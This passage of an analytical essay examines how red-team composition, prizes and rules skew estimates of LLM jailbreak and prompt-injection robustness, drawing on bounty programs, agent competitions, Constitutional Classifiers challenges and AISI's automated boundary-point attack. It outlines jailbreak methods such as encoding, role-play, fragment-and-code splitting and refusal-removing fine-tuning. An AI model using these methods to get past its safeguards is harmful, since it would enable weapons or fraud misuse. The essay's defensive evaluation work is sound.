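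A red team's attempts are seldom independent, because one person tends to try variations on one idea. Suppose ten people make 30 attempts each, and each person's attempts either all succeed or all fail. The 300 attempts then provide no more information than ten, and the upper bound rises to 26%. Dependence can also make persistence less useful to an attacker. If the 1% rate arises because one attacker in a hundred always succeeds and the rest never do, a randomly chosen attacker with 100 attempts still has only a 1% chance. Most real cases lie between full independence and full dependence.

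Some red teamers make far more attempts than others. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson et al., 2025) analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on Crucible, a website where users try to break protected language models. The median user made 18 attempts, while one user made 37,698, almost 18% of the total. Only 1.97% of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.8% of the challenges they tried. An average over attempts mostly reflects the few most persistent people, so a tester who wants to know what share of attackers would succeed should count people rather than attempts.

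The makeup of a red team matters most when the team finds no attacks or when someone uses its results to estimate a rate. A single working attack proves that a weakness exists, even if the person who found it isn't typical of attackers.

### How rules and recruitment change the sample

In 2024, the hacking convention DEF CON hosted a contest to find flaws in OLMo, an open model, and the filter that guarded it. One participant, who described the event for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, won a first bounty with an attack that switched between languages. On the second day, the organizers required all submissions to be in English because the judges had trouble grading Japanese and Korean.

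The rule made sense given the available judges, but it excluded a family of attacks that had just worked. Real attackers can use any language, but a low success rate among later submissions would have applied only to people attacking in English.

Prizes affect what people look for as well as how hard they look. The organizers also added a higher prize tier for substantial flaws backed by hundreds of samples. The same participant then gave up on jailbreaks and showed that the model would confidently summarize nonexistent laws. This won the prize for best single submission and was a useful discovery about reliability, but it took a capable attacker's time away from testing for misuse.

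The mix of skills in a sample can matter even more. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) studied a ten-day contest with 11 challenges and 504 registrants, of whom 217 solved at least one challenge. About 98% of those 217 solved the introductory challenge and 34% solved the last. Among the 124 who solved at least ten challenges, 73 solved the last one, compared with one of the other 93. Part of that gap arises because the last challenge counts toward the ten. Still, a company that recruited only from the weaker group would have concluded that its hardest defense stopped about 99% of attackers.

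### Two competitions against AI agents

Much larger samples come from competitions run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. In the spring of 2025, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, held a month-long contest with $171,800 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their rules, and more than 62,000 succeeded. The contest had 44 scenarios, such as a shopping assistant that must not sell a gun to a child.

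About 3.4% of attempts succeeded. The paper's attack success rate is 12.7% because it counts user sessions rather than attempts. Attackers eventually made every model show every target behavior, so by that measure the rate was 100%.

The 12.7% also depends on which attacks people chose. Attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, while instructions hidden in material the agent read succeeded in 27.1%. If the overall figure is a simple average over sessions, about a third of the sessions used hidden instructions. An even split would have given 16.4% with the same agents and attackers.

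The prizes rewarded the total number of successes as well as speed and being first, so participants had a reason to reuse whatever worked, which would give those attacks more weight in the data. OpenAI's o3 joined late, after participants had practiced for weeks, and Zou, Lin and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the rate of successful attacks against it.

They then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and replayed them against 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest. A single query succeeded on 20% to 60% of the behaviors, depending on the model, and ten queries succeeded on nearly all of them for most models. These static attacks transferred far better than the ones Jain and colleagues replayed, which seldom worked on other models. Selection probably explains much of the difference, because the best attacks from tens of thousands of successes are a sample of unusually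 good attackers.

A later Gray Swan competition covered only hidden instructions. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyze the data. According to its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models, and at least one attempt succeeded against each model. The competition averaged about 19,000 attempts per model, versus about 82,000 in the earlier one, and used a different mix of attacks, so comparing the two totals cannot establish whether agents had become safer.

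Comparisons within the later competition are more reliable. Attack success rates differed sharply between models, and more capable models were not consistently more robust. Attacks that worked on robust models often worked on less robust ones too, but CAISI found that the reverse was not true. A test suite built from attacks on a less robust model will therefore tend to overstate a more robust model's robustness.

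### Why people win in one study and programs in another

In 2024, many defenses looked strong because researchers had tested them with automated, single-message attacks. Li, Han and colleagues, in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, hired experienced red teamers who could hold a conversation with the model. Up to three people tried each of 240 harmful requests, and each person had 30 minutes per request. The table compares the percentage of requests on which they succeeded with the percentage on which at least one of six automated attacks did. All four defenses protected versions of Llama-3-8B.

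| Defense | Human red teamers | Any of six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | 51.7 | 8.3 |
| LAT | 75.4 | 10.0 |
| DERTA, a form of refusal training | 87.9 | 68.3 |
| Cygnet, a closed system | 70.4 | 0.0 (developer's tests) |

The successful conversations took 13 to 17 minutes on average. Li, Han and colleagues released 537 of them, containing 2,912 prompts. The results refuted the idea that these defenses were close to unbreakable, but they cannot show that people are better attackers than programs, because the human and automated attacks also differed in how many turns they used. The programs also ran with default settings. Newer automated attacks, such as X-Teaming, also use conversations.

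The human sample was narrow as well. All the red teamers were native English speakers from the United States or Canada with university degrees, and most had tested at least three leading models before. They had no technical background in biosecurity, and 30 minutes was too short for them to recover biosecurity knowledge from a model trained to forget it. When the time limit was removed, they spent 240 hours in total and succeeded on 51.2% of 43 questions, compared with 25.6% for the six programs combined. Li, Han and colleagues suspect that attackers with expertise in the subject would do better.

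Mulla and colleagues found the opposite ranking a year later. On Crucible, people solved 69.5% of the challenges they tackled with automation and 47.6% of those they tackled by hand. These rates count each pair of person and challenge once, regardless of the number of attempts. People used automation in 347 pairs, about 5% of the total, and in just over half of those the person also worked by hand. The success rate was 76.9% for fully automated pairs and 63.1% for mixed ones.

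The word "automated" means something different in each study. In the study by Li, Han and colleagues, the automated attacks came from standard programs that nobody adapted to the target, and the manual attacks came from hired experts. On Crucible, the automated group consisted of people who had written or adapted a program for a particular challenge and could revise it when it failed. The manual group was everyone else, including visitors who typed only a few prompts.

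Persistence also affected how sessions in the Crucible comparison were labelled. Mulla and colleagues initially classified any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with ten or fewer as manual, then used a trained classifier and language models to judge less obvious cases. The automated group therefore had more attempts partly by definition. Mulla and colleagues report averages of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session, but the first figure cannot be right for all 868 automated sessions, because it would imply about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the number in the dataset. If the manual average is correct, the totals imply about 72 attempts per automated session, still nine times the manual average.

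People also tended to automate the harder challenges, which makes automation's advantage more impressive. But someone who can write an attack program probably knows more about language models than the average visitor. Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, though on several of these only one or two automated efforts succeeded.

The type of goal probably matters too. A Crucible challenge ends when the attacker obtains a secret string, so a program can check immediately whether it has succeeded and try again if it hasn't. One program failed 613 times before it got the string. It is harder to check whether a model has given a usable answer to a dangerous question. A large group of people can also outperform a persistent program. The participants in Nasr and colleagues' competition together succeeded in every case where the researchers' automated search had failed.

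### An invited red team for Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tested one family of defenses, Constitutional Classifiers, against several very different samples of attackers. These classifiers are separate models that screen Claude's inputs and outputs. Another model generates their training examples using a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Developers then translate and rephrase these examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, so the training already assumes a broad distribution of attackers.

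In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, based on available time, experience and "demonstrated ethical judgment". Selecting for ethical judgment is sensible when participants will try to extract information about weapons, but it also screens out the kind of person the defense is meant to stop. About 183 participants were active and spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

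The participants had to find a single jailbreak that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 per report. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as an unguarded model's answer. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it nearly unusable.

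The number of participants is a better guide to this result than the number of hours. If none of 183 independent participants succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the share of such people who would succeed under the same conditions is about 1.6%. A share that size would still be many people if millions had access to the model. Participants could also collect the full payment for half the detail, so they had no financial reason to look for anything stronger.

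### What the target of a universal jailbreak leaves out

Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a method that reliably extracts detailed harmful information on the vast majority of questions in a subject. They chose this target because an untrained person would need help at many stages of making a weapon and could not tell a correct answer from a wrong one. Their most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. An attacker with an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps would have a 0.6% chance of getting all ten.

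This calculation applies to a novice who depends on the model for everything and has one chance at each step. An expert who lacks only one step needs only one answer. Other attackers may combine several jailbreaks or find some of the steps elsewhere. The software developer Simon Willison objected at the time that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed a worrying gap.

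The detailed results support this objection. At least four reports answered even the hardest question at the half-detail threshold, so the participants as a group answered all ten. Nine reports answered more than six questions each. Those nine might qualify as universal jailbreaks under the wording of a later paper on the same defense, which describes such jailbreaks as working on "a majority of target queries". However, Sharma and colleagues caution that the best reports mostly used harmless-sounding paraphrases and very long answers that scored well without being very useful. The number of real failures therefore lies between the headline figure of zero and the count implied by the grading.

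### From invited testers to the public

In an automated test of an improved version of the defense, classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. In February 2025, after that test, Anthropic opened a version of the defense to anyone for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people held more than 300,000 chats with this public version over roughly 3,700 hours.

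Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days of the challenge, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another borderline. Successful methods included encoding text, role-play and replacing suspicious words with harmless ones. If the challenge had ended after five days, Anthropic could have reported that nobody had broken the defense. It had announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, so the later successes may be due to the money as well as the extra time.

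The two results are compatible with the public and the invited team being equally good at finding universal jailbreaks. One universal jailbreak among 339 people is a rate of about 0.3%, and at that rate a group of 183 would find none 58% of the time. The comparison is rough because the questions and classifiers differed, and because the 339 seem to include only people who passed the first question.

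Anthropic points out that the public challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants could learn from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate suspicious accounts and patch weaknesses.

### The 2026 version and its red teams

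*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes four successive systems. The previous generation classified inputs and outputs separately, so attackers could split a request into fragments or have the model answer in a code defined only in the prompt. An exchange classifier closes much of this gap by evaluating each answer together with its prompt. The two-stage system reduces computation by using a classifier that needs little computation to select exchanges for a better one. In the production version, the first stage is a probe, a small program that reads Claude's internal activations.

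The table shows the systems' results in paid red-teaming. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets a system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
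| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

The production system had the fewest vulnerabilities found per query and refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 44% for the prototype. But the ranking depends on very few discoveries. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none, and even that calculation treats queries as independent. The guarded models also changed between tests, and Cunningham and colleagues altered the questions and payments for the two-stage system.

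A footnote about the two-stage system is more informative than the differences in rates. The bounty participants found no attack that got answers to all eight questions, but expert red teamers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. The two samples of attackers thus led to opposite conclusions about the same defense. In its public summary, Anthropic says that no red teamer has yet found a universal jailbreak, but this refers to the production version, which had received about a third as many queries as the two-stage system.

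### An automated attack from outside

AISI added a specialist team with months to develop a new algorithm, a kind of attacker that neither the bounties nor the public challenge had included. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) used an automated search that relies only on whether the classifier blocked each attempt. On November 27, 2025, they attacked the classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 against biological misuse. Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met its bounty program's standard for a universal jailbreak.

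The team graded answers by how many specific technical details they contained. According to the AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the attack raised the average score on questions it had not trained on from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% with basic additional prompting. It cost $330 and took about 660,000 queries, about twice the number of chats held by all participants in the public challenge. A similar attack on the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5 cost $210 and took 800,000 queries.

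The low price excludes the cost of the research. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack even with AISI's help, and Davies and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic designed the classifiers to resist less skilled people with smaller budgets. The search also triggered an enormous number of alarms. The companies had agreed not to ban AISI's accounts, but an ordinary account would probably have lost access long before the search finished. The attack therefore defeats a defense that judges each exchange separately, but a company that looks for patterns across many exchanges might stop it. Both companies have since developed countermeasures.

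Anthropic began running the production version of the 2026 system silently on live traffic on December 1, four days after the date of the classifiers that AISI attacked. *Constitutional Classifiers++* and AISI's paper therefore tested different defenses, with different attackers, and AISI's attack does not contradict the clean result for the production version.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports a further test from May 2026, in which AISI's method evaded the latest deployed biology classifier on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful prompts, depending on which of three Claude models the classifier protected. The models lost less than 5% of their measured ability, whereas the fragment-and-code attacks on the previous generation had cut accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% or even 32.3%. Evasion means only that the classifier did not block the exchange,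 so some of the answers may have been poor. But because the models lost so little ability, it is hard to argue that the attack gets past the classifier by making them useless.

### Attackers no red team has sampled

Developers can allow for unknown attackers by blocking more requests that come close to the forbidden ones. Anthropic did this for Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, by giving its classifiers a wider safety margin than those of earlier models. The company accepted more false alarms and combined the classifiers with access controls and monitoring. A wider margin can catch an attack that nobody anticipated, but only if the classifier still scores the request as somewhat suspicious.

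Some real attackers also have a different aim from bounty participants. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, July 2026) reported that a Russian-speaking actor had built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. Bounty participants disclose their methods for a prize, whereas someone selling a tool to customers has a reason to keep its jailbreak working after each patch. The customers don't need any jailbreaking skill, so even if only one person in a thousand can break a defense, far more may end up using the result.

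The sample of testers can also change from one model to the next. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, described the first Anthropic model that AISI did not test before release. By early 2026, AISI had found jailbreaks for every model it had tested. If the remaining testers found fewer weaknesses in Mythos 5.1 than in earlier models, AISI's absence could explain part of the decline.

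## Choosing which attackers to defend against

No red team includes every kind of attacker, so developers have to decide which attackers matter most. Researchers have argued for four rules. A developer can defend against the strongest attacker in a chosen set, weight attackers by how often they appear, weight them by the harm they are likely to do, or make sure every successful attack requires at least a certain amount of resources. These rules determine which defense a developer builds, unlike the worst-case, average-case and limited-budget claims they resemble, which describe how a finished defense performs.

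### The strongest attacker in a set

The tradition in security is to defend against the strongest attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies the reasons for this to machine learning. It assumes that attackers search deliberately for weak points and will eventually learn how the defense works, and that a defense that withstands a fully informed attacker will also withstand less informed ones. If these assumptions are true, the developer can ignore how common each type of attacker is.

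Random testing is a poor substitute for an attacker who searches for failures on purpose. If a system fails once in a billion random inputs, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, while a deliberate search may find one quickly. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) similarly defends white-box testing of language models because it allows the strongest attacks and so the most accurate measurement. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) adds that a score against any fixed attacker matters only to the extent that this attacker would find the failures that exist.

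Under this rule, the developer still has to decide which attackers belong in the set, though not how much each one counts. Carlini and colleagues accept that every defense needs reasonable limits on the attacker, since an attacker with no limits could alter the network's weights or replace the image.

Gilmer and colleagues argued early on that researchers had chosen this set badly. They counted more than 50 papers that limited attackers to small changes. They then looked for a real system whose attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable, and found no compelling example. For example, a person who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, which takes no knowledge of machine learning.

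A defense built for the wrong set of attackers can also make a system easier to attack. Many of the defenses that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed made more mistakes on ordinary images than an undefended model did, so an attacker with no skill could submit ordinary images until the model misclassified one. They also tested the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist small changes. Its accuracy fell to 0% when an attacker altered only the background around each digit. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle fooled it after a median of six tries.

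Carlini and colleagues concede that small changes to pixels don't match real threats well, but argue that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. That is a good reason to use small changes as a minimum test, but it doesn't show that a model that passes is safe. The two positions are closer than they seem, and Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both papers.

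### Weighting attackers by how often they appear

The argument for prioritizing attacks by frequency is that a deployed system is harmed only by the attacks people actually try. If most of these are simple, and every defense costs money or reduces accuracy, developers should defend against the common attacks first. Gilmer and colleagues praise a spam filter designed to resist misspelled words, because spammers were misspelling words at the time, even though the filter would still have failed in the worst case.

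Evidence from practice supports the claim that most attacks are simple. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that attackers mostly use simple tactics against machine learning systems, and that security staff therefore give little priority to the defenses researchers propose. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same case for programs that detect network intrusions. Outsiders can't see such a program's gradients, and its operators don't let them query it. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and found that all six of the most studied types of attack could apply to systems in use, but that researchers often assumed attackers had information that real attackers seldom have.

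The simplest version of the rule asks only how often any attacker is present. Suppose a defense loses *c* points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains *g* points under attack, and attackers supply a share *q* of all inputs. The defense is worth having if

q · g > (1 − q) · c, or equivalently q > c / (c + g).

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which a defense called ALP beats an undefended image classifier only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. That threshold implies that ALP gains about 13 points of accuracy under attack for each point it loses on ordinary images. A third model was more accurate than ALP on ordinary images and more robust than the undefended one, but it was never the best choice, however often attackers were present. The threshold assumes that attackers use one ten-step method, and a stronger attack that lowered ALP's accuracy could push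 it well above 7.1%.

Goodfellow, who favored this way of choosing, disagreed with his co-authors about which errors matter. They suggested that a model that errs over a larger part of the input space should be easier to attack. He replied that the size of this region is mostly irrelevant to security, and that it matters more whether attackers can find an error easily, repeat it and use it against other models.

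The main objection to choosing defenses by how common each attack is is that the frequencies change once a defense stops the common attacks. A developer who can keep updating the defense, as the makers of spam filters do, can reply that updating it as attackers change is good enough. That reply fails if a single rare attack does more damage than all the common ones together.

### Weighting attackers by expected harm

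To account for rare but damaging attackers, a developer can choose the defense θ that minimizes

Σ q(a) · ℓ(θ, a) · h(a),

where q(a) is the share of attackers of type *a*, ℓ(θ, a) their success rate and h(a) the harm each success does. This assumes that the developer can put different harms on one scale and estimate both the harm and the frequency. It also treats one very large harm as equal to many small ones with the same total.

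Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, weigh risks in a similar way. They conclude that many attacks don't justify using a robust model, because the attacks are unlikely or a measure outside the model handles them better. They also identify cases where a robust model is necessary.

For the most dangerous attackers, both estimates may be little more than guesses. If a developer estimates that somewhere between one in ten million and one in ten thousand users would try to cause mass casualties, the expected harm from those users varies by a factor of 1,000 and can outweigh everything else in the sum. Supporters of the rule can answer that choosing between two defenses often requires only a rough estimate. They can also give catastrophes extra weight if they think the sum counts them too little. With enough extra weight,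 the rule amounts to defending against the strongest attacker who could cause a catastrophe.

### Requiring a minimum cost

A developer can instead try to make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile. This works if attackers weigh costs against gains and the developer knows roughly what attackers stand to gain. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) argues that protecting against every possible attack is appropriate in high-assurance settings, but not for financially motivated crime against two billion internet users. Criminals of this kind have limited gains, face real costs, and need methods that work on a large scale.

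*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a bank customer whose password is the name of a dog. An attacker who learned that name might get into one account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts they open are worth. Most customers with weak passwords therefore come to no harm, which a test of only the weakest password would not show.

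The argument doesn't apply to attackers who want something other than money. Someone planning a mass killing needs only one success and may accept a large loss to get it. The cost of an attack can also fall after the developer has measured it. Athalye and colleagues conclude that a defense has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones, and the cost of today's best attack is a poor guide to the cost of next year's. Even the dog example depends on the cost of researching a million strangers, which is the kind of work that AI agents make cheaper.

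### One set of attackers, four different choices

An example with invented numbers shows how much the rules can differ. A company expects 1,000 attackers a year, each making one attempt. Most copy a prompt from a forum, a few are skilled hobbyists who break models for fun, and ten are fraud gangs. The company can afford one of four defenses.

| | Copiers | Hobbyists | Fraud gangs |
|---|---|---|---|
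| Attackers per year | 950 | 40 | 10 |
| Harm per success | $100 | $100 | $100,000 |
| Cost of one attempt | $3 | $60 | $300 |
| Success against defense A | 1% | 90% | 40% |
| Success against defense B | 20% | 50% | 45% |
| Success against defense C | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Success against defense D | 3% | 60% | 50% |

The expected cost of a successful attack is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of working. Against defense A, a hobbyist pays $60 / 0.9, or about $67, which is less than copiers or gangs pay. The next table shows how each defense does under each rule, with the best result in bold.

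| Defense | Highest success rate | Average success rate | Expected harm per year | Cheapest success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | **4.95%** | $404,550 | $67 |
| B | **50%** | 21.45% | $471,000 | $15 |
| C | 80% | 12.8% | **$112,700** | $30 |
| D | 60% | 5.75% | $505,250 | **$100** |

A company that counts attackers chooses A, one that worries about the strongest attacker chooses B, and one that weights attackers by harm chooses C. If the company requires every successful attack to cost at least $100, only D qualifies. But D has the highest expected harm, because the gangs can easily afford to attack it.

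Some of these choices are sensitive to assumptions about the attackers. The strongest attackers in the table are hobbyists, who do little damage. If the company left them out, C would have the lowest maximum success rate, at 10%, and the strongest-attacker rule would lead to the same choice as the expected-harm rule. If the hobbyists published their methods and all the copiers used them, A's average success rate would rise from 4.95% to about 90%, and B would have the lowest average, at about 50%.

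The choice of C is more robust. C has the lowest expected harm as long as each successful attack by a gang does more than about $2,700 of damage, so the company could have overestimated that damage by a factor of more than 30 and still have chosen correctly.

### Learning about attackers from their attacks

All of these rules except the first need information about real attackers, and the obvious source is the attacks themselves. *SHERLOC* (Choi, Ma and Alfeld, 2026) studies how much a defender can work out from these attacks. It describes an attacker by what they believe about the model, which changes they can make, and what they want. Its program searches for a combination of these that would have produced the observed attacks.

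They prove that for simple linear models the answer is not unique. For any observed attack, if two of the three characteristics are fixed, some value of the third makes that attack the best available choice. An input pushed in a certain direction could therefore come from someone who wanted that result or from someone who could push in no other direction. The part of the proof about what attackers want applies only to models whose weight matrix can be inverted. The part about abilities constructs an attacker for whom every attack at the limit of those abilities is equally good, so the observed attack is only one of many best choices.

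The experiments show the same ambiguity. Choi and colleagues scored their estimates from 0 (no better than an initial guess) to 1 (perfect knowledge of a characteristic). With linear models, the program reproduced the observed attacks almost perfectly, but its score for estimating the attacker's abilities fell from 1.00 with two input features to 0.07 with 16, even when it had extra information.

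Attacks on slightly more complex models revealed more about the attacker, because the best attack on these models varies from one input to another. With these models, the program recovered the attacker's abilities and aims almost perfectly on artificial data. But its score for the attacker's beliefs stayed near 0.5 in a test with 12 features, whether it was given 100 attacks or 5,000.

In most tests, training against the inferred attacker gave about 90% to 100% of the improvement possible from training against the real one. In one case, the program achieved 95% to 97% of that improvement despite having learned almost nothing about the attacker's beliefs. In several tests, however, even perfect information about the attacker raised the probability of a correct answer by only two to seven percentage points.

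A developer may therefore be able to learn how people attack without learning why. That is enough to weight attackers by frequency. Weighting them by harm also requires knowing what they would do if they succeeded, and two people who send the same jailbreak may have very different plans for the answer. SHERLOC also had advantages that the developer of a language model lacks. It had access to the general form of the attacker and to each input before and after the change, and all the attacks came from one source.

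It was also shown every attack it had to explain, whereas a company's logs contain only the attacks that someone noticed. Suppose half of all attacks are crude and monitors catch 90% of them, while the other half are well disguised and monitors catch 5%. Crude attacks then make up about 95% of the log. A developer who trains on the log will mainly improve the defense against crude attacks, which it already handles best.

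A developer can estimate the detection rate for each attack family by planting test attacks in the traffic, then correct the log by dividing each count by its rate. But this can't recover a family that monitors never catch, because its count is zero. Undetected attacks also weaken the evidence that real attackers avoid sophisticated methods. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that there is no concrete case of an intruder using gradients to evade detection, but investigators are most likely to miss the cases in which evasion succeeded.

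Researchers can partly avoid the problem by observing attackers directly. Allodi (2018) infiltrated a prominent Russian cybercrime market to study which attack tools people sold and why buyers adopted new ones. Such data on costs and demand doesn't depend on victims' logs, but it covers only attackers who trade with others.

### A population that changes

Even a perfect count goes out of date as attackers adopt new tools. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks (NCSC, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026; described in Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). Attackers were using AI agent software originally designed for red-teaming, together with inexpensive open models or access bought from illegal resellers. Compared with people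 working without these tools, the agents were faster, searched more thoroughly, learned immediately from failures and cost little to run.

The NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, that the tools offered nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get, and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks. The agents were also easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later ones might not be. Martin's account doesn't include the number of attacks, so "marked" can't be converted into a weight. The announcement also concerns attacks that use AI against organizations, not attacks on an AI model's safeguards. An attacker who runs an open model may not have to get past any company's safeguards.

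Public evidence changed quickly. In September, software makers were releasing security fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). On November 3, the head of the NCSC warned of an unprecedented rise in attacks in the coming months, though experts had still not seen attacks increase in line with the number of weaknesses that software makers were finding, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Three weeks later, the agency said AI-assisted attacks had begun rising in September. These statements cover different things and don't contradict each other, but a company that set its weights from public reports in October would have missed the rise.

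In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without fundamentally changing their goals. This would make attacks more frequent and less expensive, so weights and cost limits would need revising, but it would have little effect on a developer who already assumed a skilled attacker with ample resources. Even that developer may not be safe for long. In December, the agency followed with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

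### OpenAI plays the attacker

In August 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI was unusually explicit about which attacker it assumed. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as an attacker who fine-tunes the model to do as much harm as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Earlier releases had often reported only how frequently a model refused unsafe requests, which shows little about how the model behaves once someone removes the refusals.

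They assumed, in effect, the strongest attacker within a budget, someone technically skilled who could collect specialized data, had strong reinforcement learning systems and could spend seven figures in dollars on computing. They excluded anyone able to build a comparable model from scratch.

The researchers used the same reinforcement learning software that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it public and internal datasets and artificial exercises in finding errors in laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 challenges that require breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program or decoding a hidden message.

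In biology, the fine-tuned model improved substantially on many tests. It scored one point higher than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, on one of four internal benchmarks and lower on the other three. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" risk level, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. In tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, an existing open-weight model that also had a browser.

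Fine-tuning for cybersecurity raised scores on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and they stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, every model failed completely unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They note that an attacker working privately might accept that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live network probably would not.

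Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available, and the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. Their conclusion depends on the comparison with what attackers could already get, as well as on the attacker they chose. They warn that a series of releases could each add a small amount by this measure and together add a great deal. They also did not give the other open-weight models the same malicious training, which probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

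A different attacker could still have obtained more. Wallace and colleagues list several gaps in their own attempt:

- Their training data was small and incomplete, and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. A government agency or an experienced criminal group might have better material.
- They used simple tools. Other researchers have improved results by having one agent divide a task among several others.
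- They did not continue pretraining on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

OpenAI's evidence on the last point is indirect. o4-mini, another of its models, had trained on about twice as much biology text but did no better on biology tests, which suggests that restoring the text might not help much.

A weaker attacker, without the seven-figure budget, might have done nearly as well in biology. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding a browser, and many people have already published versions of other open models with refusals removed. The study did not cover attackers with other aims, such as fraud or harassment.

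### When the developer keeps the model

The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw the copies after release, so it has to choose a defense for attackers who may not exist yet. Wallace and colleagues cite the lack of meaningful ways to intervene after release as a reason to give more weight to the comparison with existing models. A company that hosts its model can correct a wrong choice. Suppose the company in the example starts with defense A and switches to C after the first 100 attackers. Its expected harm for the year is then about $142,000, only $29,000 more than if it had started with C. If it had released the weights with defense A, the expected harm would have been $292,000 higher than with C, and the difference would recur every year.

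This makes it more reasonable for the operator of a hosted service to weight attackers by frequency, provided that the operator notices mistakes and no single successful attack would be catastrophic. For irreversible harms, hosted and open models both need a defense against the strongest plausible attacker. The set of plausible attackers can still be smaller for a hosted model, because outsiders don't have its weights and so can't edit them.

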